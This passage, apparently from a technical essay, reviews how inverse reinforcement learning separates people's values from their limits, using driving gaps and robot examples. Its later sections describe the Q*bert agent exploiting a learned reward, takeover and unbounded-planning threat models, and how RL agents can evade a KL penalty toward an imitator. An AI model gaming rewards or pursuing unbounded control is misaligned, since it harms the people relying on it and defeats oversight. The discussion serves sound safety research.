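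If a person chooses among three actions in each of ten situations, there are 30 rewards to find. Her behaviour provides only 20 independent numbers, because her probabilities of choosing the three actions must add up to one in each situation, so ten numbers remain free. If her beliefs about where each action leads are also unknown, the usual count adds another 300 unknowns, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists have tackled the same problem.

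More recent theory has not removed this ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour alone determines the reward only up to a function of the situation, like $v$. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite lists of situations and actions to continuous quantities such as speed and distance.

Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of how often a person takes each action is a reward function that always fits their behaviour perfectly. Suppose a driver keeps a two-second gap 90 per cent of the time and a one-second gap 10 per cent of the time. Rewards of −0.1 and −2.3 then reproduce her driving without any reference to crashes. A car that planned with these rewards, choosing as randomly as she does, would still keep the two-second gap 90 per cent of the time however fast it reacted, so inverse reinforcement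 learning would have the same result as behaviour cloning.

Two rewards that fit observed behaviour equally well in one setting can lead to different behaviour when abilities or surroundings change. Rawat and Rust describe a self-driving car that learns its reward from city driving. It may do well in the city but fail on country roads, because part of what looked like the drivers' preferences was an adjustment to city traffic.

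### When the person may be irrational

These results assume that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The person's biases and mistakes are part of the planner. A pair of $p$ and $R$ fits the person if $p(R)$ equals their behaviour.

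If an observer knows what a person would do in every situation and how the environment works, but nothing about her planner, every reward function fits her behaviour. This is because her planner might ignore the reward and produce the same behaviour anyway. Watching her in more environments doesn't help.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. For the driver with the two-second gap, these explanations are all close to the shortest possible:

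- She values nothing and keeps the gap anyway.
- She values doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action that scores highest at that moment.
- She dislikes doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action that scores lowest.

Each of these explanations contains little more than a description of the driver's behaviour, which any explanation has to include in some form. Reversing an explanation also adds almost nothing to its length. Recordings that fit a driver who wants to avoid crashes and is good at it also fit one who wants to crash and is equally bad at it. These proofs require a programming language in which a short program can reverse a sign or find the highest score.

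Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would find reasonable is longer than the three above. They state this as a conjecture because they cannot define "reasonable" precisely. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about which choices are irrational. In one experiment they cite, an irrelevant number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's irrationality would have to include such details.

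One unproven reply is that human behaviour is complicated too, so a long explanation of it need not be longer than the behaviour itself. The shortest program that produces the behaviour may well work by representing what people want and where they go wrong, and a search for short explanations would then find the reasonable one first. The counterargument, also unproven, is that a reasonable explanation must say which actions are mistakes, which a program that only reproduces behaviour can leave out.

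Even if the reply is right, describing the driver as wanting to crash is still almost as simple as describing her as not wanting to. To rule out the first description, we have to assume that drivers generally don't want to crash. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They note that people often agree about one another's mistakes, so people must already share assumptions of this kind.

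The assumptions needed to interpret a driver's following gap are fairly modest: drivers dislike crashes and delays, and they usually leave a larger gap when they expect to need one. Engineers can measure slow reflexes and weak brakes, so these need not be treated as part of an unknown planner. Mistaken beliefs, like that of the commuter who wrongly thinks his brakes are worn, are harder to allow for.

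Hong and Bhatia (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that if the assumed planner misses even a small, carefully chosen bias in a person's behaviour, the inferred reward can be wrong by any amount. Under further assumptions that they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person.

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations, including one of driving, in which irrational behaviour sometimes made it easier to infer a reward, if the observer knew what kind of irrationality it was. Wrongly assuming that people made only random mistakes harmed the inference much more than the irrationality itself did. In one case, a short-sighted agent headed for a small reward because it couldn't see a larger one further away. An observer who missed this would conclude that the agent hardly cared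 about the larger reward.

### Watching someone at different levels of ability

If a person's skill changes while her values stay the same, her second margin can help tell the two apart. Suppose the engineers don't know how steady the person at the edge is, but they know that a heavy backpack doubles her error. With the backpack on, she should stop 6.51 metres away if her error without it was 1 metre, 6.59 metres away if it was 0.9, and 6.82 metres away if it was 0.5. The engineers can therefore use her new margin to work out both her skill and her dread of falling.

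In practice, the measurement would have to be very accurate. If she stops at 6.51 metres and the engineers' figure is off by 10 centimetres, they would put her loss from a fall at about 360 or 5,600 units instead of 1,000, depending on the direction of the error. A person's aim varies from day to day, so measuring it that accurately may take many attempts. The backpack must also not change her values, and she must know how much it unsteadies her.

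Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider two people who share a reward function but whose actions have different effects, or who discount the future differently. If these differences are varied enough, the two people's combined behaviour determines the reward function up to an added constant. Behaviour cannot reveal the constant, because adding the same amount to every reward changes nobody's plans.

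Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "varied enough" into a test that a computer can run. With $n$ situations and $k$ actions, the reward can be recovered up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1$$

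where $T^1$ and $T^2$ describe what each person's actions lead to, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are their discount factors. Each person has an unknown function $v$ made up of $n$ numbers, so there are $2n$ unknowns. Because both people must have the same reward, the matrix gives a set of equations for those unknowns. A rank of $2n-1$ means that the equations settle everything except the constant.

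In one simulation by Rolland and colleagues, two agents with the same reward moved around a grid of 100 squares, but one was less skilful. A random move to a neighbouring square replaced that agent's chosen move 40 per cent of the time, and the other's 20 per cent of the time. This difference was enough to recover the reward. The researchers note that observing one person whose circumstances change would work as well as observing two people.

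The method fails if some part of the situation, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including what people do. In that case, no number of demonstrators is enough to determine the reward. A driver may love sunny days, but she can't cause them, so her driving may not reveal that preference.

Engineers may not need the exact reward, just as they didn't need the exact loss to set the machine's margin at the edge. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits the demonstrators also gives the best behaviour in a new setting when watching another expert there would not narrow the possible rewards further. In a version of the grid with wind, they never recovered the true reward, but the reward they inferred from four agents in different winds produced the best behaviour in a wind they had not used.

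Both theorems assume that the observer knows how each person's actions turn out, which includes knowing each person's skill. They also assume that each person acts on an accurate idea of her own skill, though real people often don't.

### People with the same aims

Recording several people is often easier than changing one person's abilities, but engineers then have to assume that everyone has the same values. Suppose one person has an error of 1 metre and counts a fall as 1,000 units, so she stops at 3.46 metres. A second person has an error of half a metre but counts a fall as a million units, so he stops at 2.61 metres instead of the 1.83 metres he would choose if he shared her values.

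Engineers who know only that he is twice as steady as she is, and who assume that the two share the same values, would mistake two careful people for clumsy people who hardly mind falling. They would conclude that her error is 3.3 metres, that his is 1.7 metres, and that both count a fall as only about 14 units.

A third person would make this mistake easier to detect, because one shared value will usually not fit all three margins if the people's values differ. Choosing people with similar reasons for being careful would also help, such as professional drivers who work the same route for the same employer, though even they may differ in how much they fear a crash.

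### Measured limits, known stakes and direct questions

Engineers can also measure a person's limits directly. A driving simulator can record her reaction time, and a test track can show how hard her car brakes. For the person at the edge, mismeasuring her skill by about 6 per cent still doubles or halves her inferred loss from a fall. But a change of that size in the inferred loss makes little difference to the margin kept by a machine without rare lapses.

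A person's safety margin depends on how skilled she thinks she is, but a measurement shows only her actual skill. Pointing experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that some people overestimate their own error. If someone with an error of 0.5 metres thinks it is 1 metre, she will stop 3.46 metres from the edge even if she counts a fall as a loss of only 1,000 units. Engineers who know her true error but not her belief would infer that she counts it as a loss of 3 × 10¹⁰ units.

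Researchers can infer what someone believes by observing her where her aims are already known. Rawat and Rust describe work on professional tennis players. Because researchers can reasonably assume that the players want to win the game, they could infer from the players' serves what the players believed about their chances. Similarly, experimenters can use the pointing task with prizes and penalties to infer how much scatter people allow for, provided people simply want to earn as much as possible.

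Knowing the value of one option in each situation can also be enough to infer a person's rewards. Rawat and Rust report that researchers studying readers of serial fiction set the value of giving up on a story at zero and measured the appeal of reading on against it. If that value is wrong, the inferred rewards are wrong too, even though they reproduce the behaviour perfectly.

Engineers could also ask people how much delay they would accept to avoid a crash, or how well they think they can brake. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's accounts of their own values can change even with the order of the questions. An answer is also behaviour, so using it as evidence means assuming that the person is honest and knows her own mind. That assumption is often reasonable for questions about driving, and making it would at least let engineers rule out a driver who wants to crash.

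*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw, 2021) studied yes-or-no decisions that people make without being sure of the facts, and found that their preferences are easier to identify when the uncertainty is greater. Under certain conditions, this works even if people don't decide optimally. For example, if the person with the calculator starts paying for it once her chance of a mistake rises above 5 per cent, she must consider a mistake 20 times as bad as the fee. Her choices on sums she finds trivial or hopeless reveal almost nothing about this, because nearly anyone would choose the same way.

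## Which methods separate values from limits, and how well do they work?

Every method for separating a person's values from her limits requires an assumption about her, such as what she was able to do, what she believed or how she feels about risk. Researchers developed most of these methods between 2015 and 2023 and tested them on small simulated worlds, old video games and robot arms. Some researchers returned to attitudes to risk in 2025 and 2026.

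### What the teacher could have shown

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) starts with a person teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. She steers the arm with a joystick, and some of the coffee spills however hard she tries. A robot that copies her will spill it too. To learn that she wants the cup upright, the robot has to consider that she may have been unable to keep it upright.

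A teacher's choice set is everything she is able to show. The robot assumes that she probably shows one of the better movements in that set, according to a formula known as the Boltzmann model:

$$P(\xi \mid r, \Xi) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi' \in \Xi} e^{\beta r(\xi')}}$$

Here $\xi$ is the movement she shows, $\Xi$ is her choice set and $r$ scores each movement by how much she values it. $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the best movement. If $\beta$ is 0, she picks at random, and if it is very large, she always picks the best. The robot compares several possible rewards $r$ and shifts its belief towards those that make her demonstration likely.

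Suppose she spills three quarters of the coffee, the least she can manage, and the robot considers only two rewards, one for spilling as little as possible and one for spilling as much as possible. Each reward runs from 0 to 1 with the share saved or spilled, and $\beta$ is 5. If the robot assumes she could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, one demonstration makes it 92 per cent sure that she wants to spill coffee. If it knows she could only have spilled 75 or 100 per cent, it becomes 78 per cent sure that she wants to save coffee.

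A robot will rarely know the teacher's exact choice set, so Jonnavittula and Losey ask whether it is worse to include options she doesn't have or to leave out options she does. Their proofs assume that she always shows her best option, so each demonstration either fits a reward or rules it out. Adding options can only rule out more rewards, possibly including the true one, and in the worst case the robot becomes certain of a wrong reward. Leaving options out can only rule out fewer. In the worst case, the robot considers only the demonstration itself, which is then the best option under every reward, so it learns nothing.

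The second guarantee is weaker for real teachers, who make mistakes. If the robot leaves out an option that was the main evidence against a wrong reward, it can come to favour that reward.

The robot could instead wait for the teacher to show everything she can do, including her failures. But she is trying to teach the task, so she rarely shows her worst. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the chance that she shows a given worst option at least once in $N$ demonstrations is at most

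$$1 - \left[\frac{|\Xi| - 2 + e^{\beta}}{|\Xi| - 1 + e^{\beta}}\right]^N$$

where $|\Xi|$ is the number of options. With two options, tilting the cup or flipping it over, and $\beta = 5$, she flips it at least once in 50 demonstrations with a probability of at most 29 per cent. This figure depends heavily on $\beta$. For a less reliable teacher, with $\beta = 3$, the limit is 91 per cent.

Jonnavittula and Losey therefore have the robot generate the alternatives. For each demonstration, it works out what would have happened if the teacher had been less steady, had given fewer commands or had held the joystick still for longer. Most of these versions spill more coffee, so by comparison the real demonstration looks like an attempt to keep the cup upright.

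Ten students tested the method on a real robot arm. Each gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks, all of which the experimenters had made impossible to do well. In the coffee task, for example, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. When the robot assumed the students could demonstrate any motion, it learned to repeat their flaws. With the new method, it estimated their aims more accurately and moved more as they wanted, and they preferred it in a survey. The method also did better than a version that generated only unsteady alternatives to the demonstrations. The study was small, though, and engineers may have to retune the method for each new setting.

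### A driver who cannot react faster

At 30 metres per second, the driver's shortest safe gap is 2.1 seconds, and that is the gap she keeps. The robot reacts faster and needs only 0.8 seconds. Suppose it considers two explanations for her behaviour. One is that she wants the shortest safe gap and loses a point for every second of it. The other is that she likes having 2.1 seconds of space and loses a point for every second her gap differs from that.

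If the possible gaps are 0.8, 2.1 and 3.4 seconds, and $\beta = 5$ again, the result depends on which gaps the engineers count as safe. If they count all three because all three are safe for the car, one observation makes the robot more than 99 per cent sure that she simply likes the space, so the car keeps the human gap. If they remove 0.8 seconds because she could not stop in time at that gap, both explanations fit equally well and the robot remains undecided.

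Using the correct choice set prevents a confident mistake, but it doesn't show how she would drive with faster reactions. To find out, engineers could change her ability, as the backpack did for the person at the edge. For example, a tone could warn her on a test track just before the car ahead brakes.

Choice sets are harder to define for caution than for coffee. The driver can easily follow 0.8 seconds behind another car, but she can't stop in an emergency from that distance. Recordings of uneventful journeys don't show this limit because they contain no emergencies. Engineers have to measure her reaction time separately and use it to judge each alternative.

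Invented alternatives could even make the robot car more cautious than she is. A clumsier driver would often drift too close to the vehicle ahead. If the robot car scores distance instead of crash risk, it may learn from the comparison that more distance is always better, and leave a three-second gap.

Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations come a little closer to this problem. One simulated person had to steer around lava but could see only a short distance. Others balanced a pole or landed a spacecraft while changing their commands only as often as a real person could. The method usually identified what these people wanted, but the researchers measured the robot's beliefs about rewards rather than how far it stayed from the lava.

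### False beliefs and poor eyesight

A driver who is wrong about her brakes may behave perfectly sensibly given what she believes. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, try to recover such beliefs. They assume that a person values an action $a$ in situation $s$ at

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $V$ is the value of the situation $s'$ that follows, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. $T$ stands for what she thinks will happen, which may differ from what actually happens. The method first observes her on tasks where the researchers know $R$, and finds the beliefs that best explain her actions. It then uses those beliefs to infer $R$ on new tasks.

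The method needs several tasks with known goals. With only one task, anything the person did could be explained by assuming she thought every action led straight to the goal.

One test used a simulated person who moved around a grid but had mixed up the direction buttons. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that she knew the buttons, failed to find her reward. The new method, which learned her beliefs about the buttons first, found it accurately. A method that inferred her beliefs and reward at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the new method.

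Twelve people then tried to land a spacecraft in a game. They often crashed, and their commands would have suited a slower version of the game. The software estimated what each player expected a command to do and replaced it with one that would have that effect. With this help, players crashed less and landed successfully more often. Because everyone's aim was known, the study supports the estimates of beliefs but doesn't test whether those estimates help to infer a real person's values.

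Engineers could use the same approach with the commuter who wrongly thinks his brakes are worn. On a test track, they could ask him to brake as late as he can and still stop before a line, then infer from when he brakes how well he thinks his brakes work. They could then allow for this belief when they interpret the gap he leaves to the car ahead on the motorway.

*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that estimates what an agent wants together with how well it sees and how steadily it moves. In one simulation, an agent that has to reach a target sees its own position clearly only near a light, so it goes to the light first. A standard method that left out the agent's poor eyesight wrongly attributed this detour to a preference for that side of the room.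 The new method correctly attributed it to the need to see better. Similarly, a driver who slows down at a bend behind a hedge may prefer to go slowly there, or may just be unable to see around it.

On a simulated reaching task, the typical error in the estimates was 11 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for the standard method. But the simulated agents planned their movements the way the method assumed, and real people may not. The method also needs equations for how the body moves and what kinds of error it makes.

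### Temptation and other biases

A driver may intend to leave a two-second gap behind the car ahead but follow more closely whenever she is late for work. Her recorded gap is narrower than she would choose on reflection, and a machine that is never late need not copy it. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) infer a person's preferences jointly with her false beliefs and her susceptibility to this kind of temptation. Their simulated person values a reward $d$ steps away at $1/(1+kd)$ of its full worth, so a nearby treat can seem better than a larger benefit she planned for.

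In one test, a person eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, reaching the café by a detour that avoids passing a doughnut shop. A model that ignores temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts. The new model, which accounts for temptation, put the chance that she prefers the café at 59 per cent, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges thought she did. Both figures are close to even, and they show only that the model agrees with people's guesses, because the diner was invented and had no preferences to check.

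Both methods require researchers to decide in advance which kinds of mistake people make. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the mistakes from data with a neural network that imitates how a person plans. They trained it either on some tasks with known rewards or by assuming that the person plans fairly well. Without either, the method failed, as the impossibility results would suggest.

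The simulated demonstrators included an overconfident one, who underestimated the chance of slipping off course, and an underconfident one, who made needless detours around danger. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an imitator earned after inferring what these demonstrators wanted. In the first column, the method assumed that they were rational and planned exactly, without a neural network.

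| Demonstrator | Assumed rational, exact planning | Learned biases, some rewards known | Learned biases, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 98% | 82% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 99% | 87% | 89% |
| Overconfident, with random mistakes | 9% | 79% | 86% |
| Underconfident, with random mistakes | 92% | 91% | 92% |

When demonstrators made no random mistakes, wrongly treating them as rational worked better than learning their biases, because the neural network that learned the biases planned less precisely. When the overconfident demonstrator also made random mistakes, treating it as rational failed almost completely. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, methods should combine learning with what psychologists know about human biases.

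We can learn little about margins from these scores. Shah and colleagues suspect that assuming rationality often worked because the demonstrator reached the best square anyway. An imitator that has identified the best square can go there and stay, even if it has wrongly estimated how much the demonstrator minded the danger on the way.

### Attitudes to risk

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, a paper presented in 2021, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues asked people to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping would mean a late fee. In one version the light turned red only 5 per cent of the time, so driving on was better on average, but most people stopped.

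The researchers predicted these choices with a version of prospect theory, in which people respond to distorted rewards and probabilities. For a loss with probability $p$, the distorted probability is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^\delta}{\big(p^\delta + (1-p)^\delta\big)^{1/\delta}}$$

With $\delta = 0.69$, for example, a 5 per cent chance feels like 11 per cent. This model predicted people's decisions much better than one that assumed they maximised their average reward but made random mistakes.

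A model can predict the driver's choice well without showing whether her caution is a value or a mistake. Suppose the late fee is $50. She may stop because she treats a 5 per cent chance of a $500 fine as 11 per cent, making the expected fine about $56. Or she may judge the chance correctly but mind the fine as much as losing more than $1,000. A machine that judges the chance correctly should drive on in the first case and stop in the second. In Kwon and colleagues' fitted model, which included both explanations, people seemed to overestimate the chance of a red light and undervalue the benefit of getting through.

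Cautious people can also reveal less about what they want. *Human irrationality* gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards she prefers. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so an observer learns more from the optimist.

In *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?*, a 2025 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Muni, Derman and colleagues describe another difficulty with imitating experts who care about risk. Such an expert's best choice can depend on what has already happened. Suppose a trader must finish the day with at least £100. With £120 in hand she refuses a bet that could lose £30, but with £80 she accepts it, because otherwise she will miss her target. An imitator that sees the bet but not her earlier gains and losses will sometimes gamble when she wouldn't. Muni and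 colleagues show that standard imitation methods miss some of the best policies for experts like her.

*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) treats imitation as matching the whole distribution of a demonstrator's results. This can preserve information about risk that an average loses, but the results also reflect the demonstrator's abilities. In the edge model, the clumsy agent loses 3.46 units on every attempt that doesn't end in a fall, because it stops 3.46 metres back. A skilled agent that matched those results would have to stop just as far back, so it would be as over-cautious as a clone.

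A demonstrator may also have taken a risk and been lucky. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) sets up a toy problem in which the demonstrator twice takes an action that could have trapped it permanently, but escapes both times. The imitator can either reproduce the whole demonstration and risk getting trapped, or reproduce only the less risky part. Someone who has tailgated for years without a crash leaves a similar record, and an imitator that treats that record as proof of safety will be too bold.

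### Learning from better and worse examples

Engineers can also ask which of several demonstrations is better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, train a reward function $r$ to predict these rankings. If $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$ are two demonstrations, the predicted chance that $\tau_j$ is better is

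$$\frac{e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_j} r(s)}}{e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_i} r(s)} + e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_j} r(s)}}$$

Each demonstration's total reward is the sum of the rewards for every situation $s$ in it. An imitator then looks for behaviour that earns a higher total than the best demonstration. A reward of zero everywhere fits any single demonstration, but it gives them all the same total, so it can't explain why one is better than another.

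Given twelve ranked recordings of a program learning each game, the method beat the best recording in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout it scored 221 points, against 32 for the best recording. In Hero it scored 0, although the best recording had 13,235 points. Given recordings of human beginners, it beat the best one in three of five games.

In Q*bert it scored 32,346 points against 800, mostly by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, which no recording showed. The reward function it had learned predicted the true score poorly, but this trick happened to earn points. In a car, an unexpected way of earning reward could be dangerous.

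Rankings could easily mislead a car about how closely to follow. Suppose people prefer a gap of 2.5 seconds to one of 3, and 2 seconds to 2.5. A reward for shorter gaps explains both choices, but a car that maximised it would drive up to the bumper ahead. Engineers could add a recording with a one-second gap that people rank lower because the driver nearly crashed. The car would then learn not to drive so close, but the limit it learned would reflect the driver's slow reactions. To learn its own limit, it needs information about its own crashes or a way to calculate when it would crash.

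### Teachers with different bodies

Another group of methods starts from the physical differences between demonstrator and imitator. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (Cao, Hao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a three-joint arm that learns to put a book on a shelf from recordings of a seven-joint arm. The seven-joint arm can reach around the books already there, but the three-joint arm would knock into them, so it can only use recordings that go over the top.

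The method first trains the imitator to follow each recording as closely as its body allows. It then gives the recording a weight

$$w = \exp\left(\frac{-\sum_t \gamma^t d_t - C}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $d_t$ is how far the imitator is from the demonstrated position at step $t$, $\gamma$ reduces the influence of later steps, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. $C$ is chosen so that the recording the imitator can follow best gets a weight of 1. The imitator then learns mostly from recordings with high weights. In four simulated environments and on a real arm, it did better than with earlier methods.

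Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, also consider how good each recording is. They note that the best route around an obstacle differs between a car that can turn freely, one that can only make right-angled turns and one that can't turn at all. Their method therefore combines two scores, one for whether the imitator can follow a recording and one for how well the recorded agent does the task.

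These methods mostly measure whether the imitator can do what was demonstrated, but over-caution usually comes from the demonstrator's limits. A car with fast reactions can keep a two-second gap perfectly, so a recording of that gap gets the highest feasibility score. A heavy lorry can also keep a small car's gap on an uneventful journey, and the score would show that the gap is too short for the lorry only if the recordings included hard braking. Scoring each recording by how well it does the task can favour the best human driving available, but it cannot add a safe shorter gap that nobody demonstrated.

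In *To Follow or not to Follow*, Lee, Hu and colleagues (2019) give the imitator more freedom. Their robot chooses which steps of a demonstration to aim for, skips those it can't reach, and moves between the others at its own pace. In one simulation, a robot with a shorter reach than its demonstrator learned to leave out the movements that were too far for it. The robot doesn't have to copy a slow teacher's timing, but it is rewarded for reaching the teacher's positions, so it still has an incentive to repeat the teacher's detours.

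### From toy tasks to margins

None of these experiments tested whether a more capable imitator ended up with the margin its demonstrator would have chosen. The tests by Evans, Shah and Straub and their colleagues used simulated demonstrators, as did Reddy and colleagues when they tested inferring rewards. Jonnavittula and Losey worked with real people but taught robots to handle objects. Kwon and colleagues predicted whether people would stop, but did not work out what a more capable driver should do. The closest practical evidence comes from the 2026 experiments that retimed robots to match the speed of people's bare hands, but those experiments copied a faster human pace instead of inferring what people valued.

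The pointing task would be a better test, because experimenters know the prizes and penalties and can measure how much each person's touches scatter. They could hide the penalties from an algorithm, let it infer them from where people aim, and give the inferred penalties to a robot whose touches scatter a tenth as much. If the algorithm works, the robot should aim closer to the penalty circle than the people did, at about the point that earns the most given its accuracy.

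## When should a more capable agent keep the human margin anyway?

Suppose engineers have correctly inferred a driver's values and worked out that their car could safely follow 0.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, instead of her 2.1. They may still have good reasons to keep the gap at 2.1.

### What a spare margin is good for

One reason to keep the human margin is to protect the driver behind. Suppose the cars from earlier are travelling at 30 metres per second and the one in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared. A machine following at the shortest safe distance, 24.75 metres, has to brake at 6 to avoid hitting it. With the human gap of 63.75 metres, it could brake at about 4. A person behind the machine who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 needs a gap of 45 metres in the first case, but only about 13 in the second.

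A car optimised only for its own safety and speed will ignore this benefit. CHAI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Automated Vehicles a Lesson in Manners* (2017) describes Berkeley research on the problem. As engineers got better at optimising each car for its own goals, the cars went from too conservative to too aggressive. The researchers proposed adding a courtesy term to the car's objective.

The two-second gap kept by human drivers also gives some protection against dangers that the safe-gap formula leaves out, including ones nobody anticipated. If a ladder falls off the car ahead and stays where it lands, the machine hits it at about 58 miles per hour from the short gap and at about 32 from the two-second gap.

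The machine may also misjudge its own reliability. In the edge model, rare lapses that the machine didn't know about were enough to make the human margin the better choice, and too narrow a margin did far more harm than too wide a one.

Trial and error is a poor way to discover mistakes that can't be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with two untried actions. One leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one. Human habits can supply the missing information, because people have already tried many of the alternatives and some have crashed as a result.

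### What passengers want

Passengers may want a wide gap for reasons unrelated to reflexes. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive in a simulator, then brought them back to ride in simulated driverless cars. The cars drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and the rider's own. The researchers disguised the rider's own style by changing the scenery and smoothing the steering.

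Overall, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own, with features such as longer gaps and slower turns. The difference was statistically significant in only two of the four driving tasks. In one of the others, several students had driven more defensively than the defensive car. One of them, while riding in a car that used their own style, said it left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

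In each task, 80 to 93 per cent of students preferred the driving style they believed was closest to their own, but 46 to 67 per cent identified their own style incorrectly. Recordings of how someone drives may therefore be poor evidence of how she wants to be driven. Basu and colleagues note that earlier research found people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control. A passenger can't brake, and she may not know what the car has noticed.

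The study was small, and the simulator didn't move, which may have affected how fast the cars seemed to go. But a later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), also found that only some people wanted a car to drive as they did. Most preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic. Participants in this study also had trouble telling the styles apart. The researchers suggest that people may become comfortable with more aggressive driving as they come to trust the technology.

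In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), people who had used real robotaxis liked the cars' constant attention to the road and the standardised ride. That is a reason for a company to choose one driving style and keep to it, but not a reason to prefer a wide gap or a narrow one.

### Would a perfect imitator be safe?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced machine trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let it die out if they did. Taking control and letting humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and an advanced machine should imitate people better than that.

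Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents trained to pursue long-term goals as competently as possible. They consider the second kind dangerous and want regulators to restrict it without burdening imitators. An engineer who infers what someone wants, and then has a machine use all its abilities to plan for it, has built something closer to the dangerous kind. Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore favours copying the human margin over recalculating it.

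Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) warns that an imitator might turn into such an agent by accident. People's decisions involve planning, so a flexible imitator that favours simple explanations will probably learn to plan too, but it is unlikely to plan exactly as people do. A person might plan only a limited time ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, and the imitator might not learn those limits. A machine that copied a shopkeeper might then try to secure her supplies for ever, when she only wanted enough for next week. Krueger was unsure how serious the problem is, and noted that small errors in the imitation might be harmless.

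Cohen and Hutter reply that the recordings would rule out limitless planning. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is trying hard, but doesn't first take over the world to prevent interruptions. Some recorded actions may happen to be the best possible, but an imitator would need an oddly complicated rule to plan like a person in most situations and without limits in a few. If a slightly different rule fits the recordings better, training should find it.

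During training, a neural network could learn that people plan before it learns how limited their planning is, and it could be dangerous until it learns those limits.

Nobody has ever controlled humanity, because nobody has been able to. Like the two-second gap, this restraint could come from people's values or from their limits. The difference matters only if the imitator gains powers that no person has had, because the recordings can't show what people would do with them. Most people would surely still reject extinction, but we can be less confident that they would give up lesser kinds of control.

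Speed alone could make an imitator more capable than the person it copies. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* recommends building a faithful simulation of a human and running it faster as technology improves. The simulation would make the same choices as the person but could do more in the same time, so her habit of correcting mistakes afterwards might no longer be safe.

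### How a reward can defeat a good imitation

Engineers who train a machine with a reward often penalise its KL divergence from an imitator, as Cornelisse and colleagues did with their cars. The hope, as with Christiano's copycat, is that the machine won't do anything a person wouldn't do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain how this can fail:

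1. The imitator only approximates the person. Its training heavily penalises it for giving a low probability to something she did, but hardly at all for leaving a little probability on something she would never do.
2. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator has to spread its probability more widely, because it has no recordings with which to rule actions out.
3. It is especially slow to rule out behaviour that is simple to describe, such as saying nothing from now on.
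4. An agent trained on the reward can choose whichever of these behaviours scores best. It pays a penalty when it starts. The imitator then sees the new pattern and expects it to continue, so the agent pays almost nothing to carry on.

Suppose the imitator assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to the person starting to drive through every junction without slowing. The agent's penalty for adopting that behaviour for the rest of its life is about ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If the person would never drive this way, the agent's divergence from her is infinite, even though its divergence from the imitator is small.

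Cohen and colleagues prove a general result about an ideal imitator that considers every explanation a computer could run and gives shorter ones more weight. When some event $E$ happens for the first time, there is a policy that achieves nearly the highest score the agent could expect, at a total penalty of at most about

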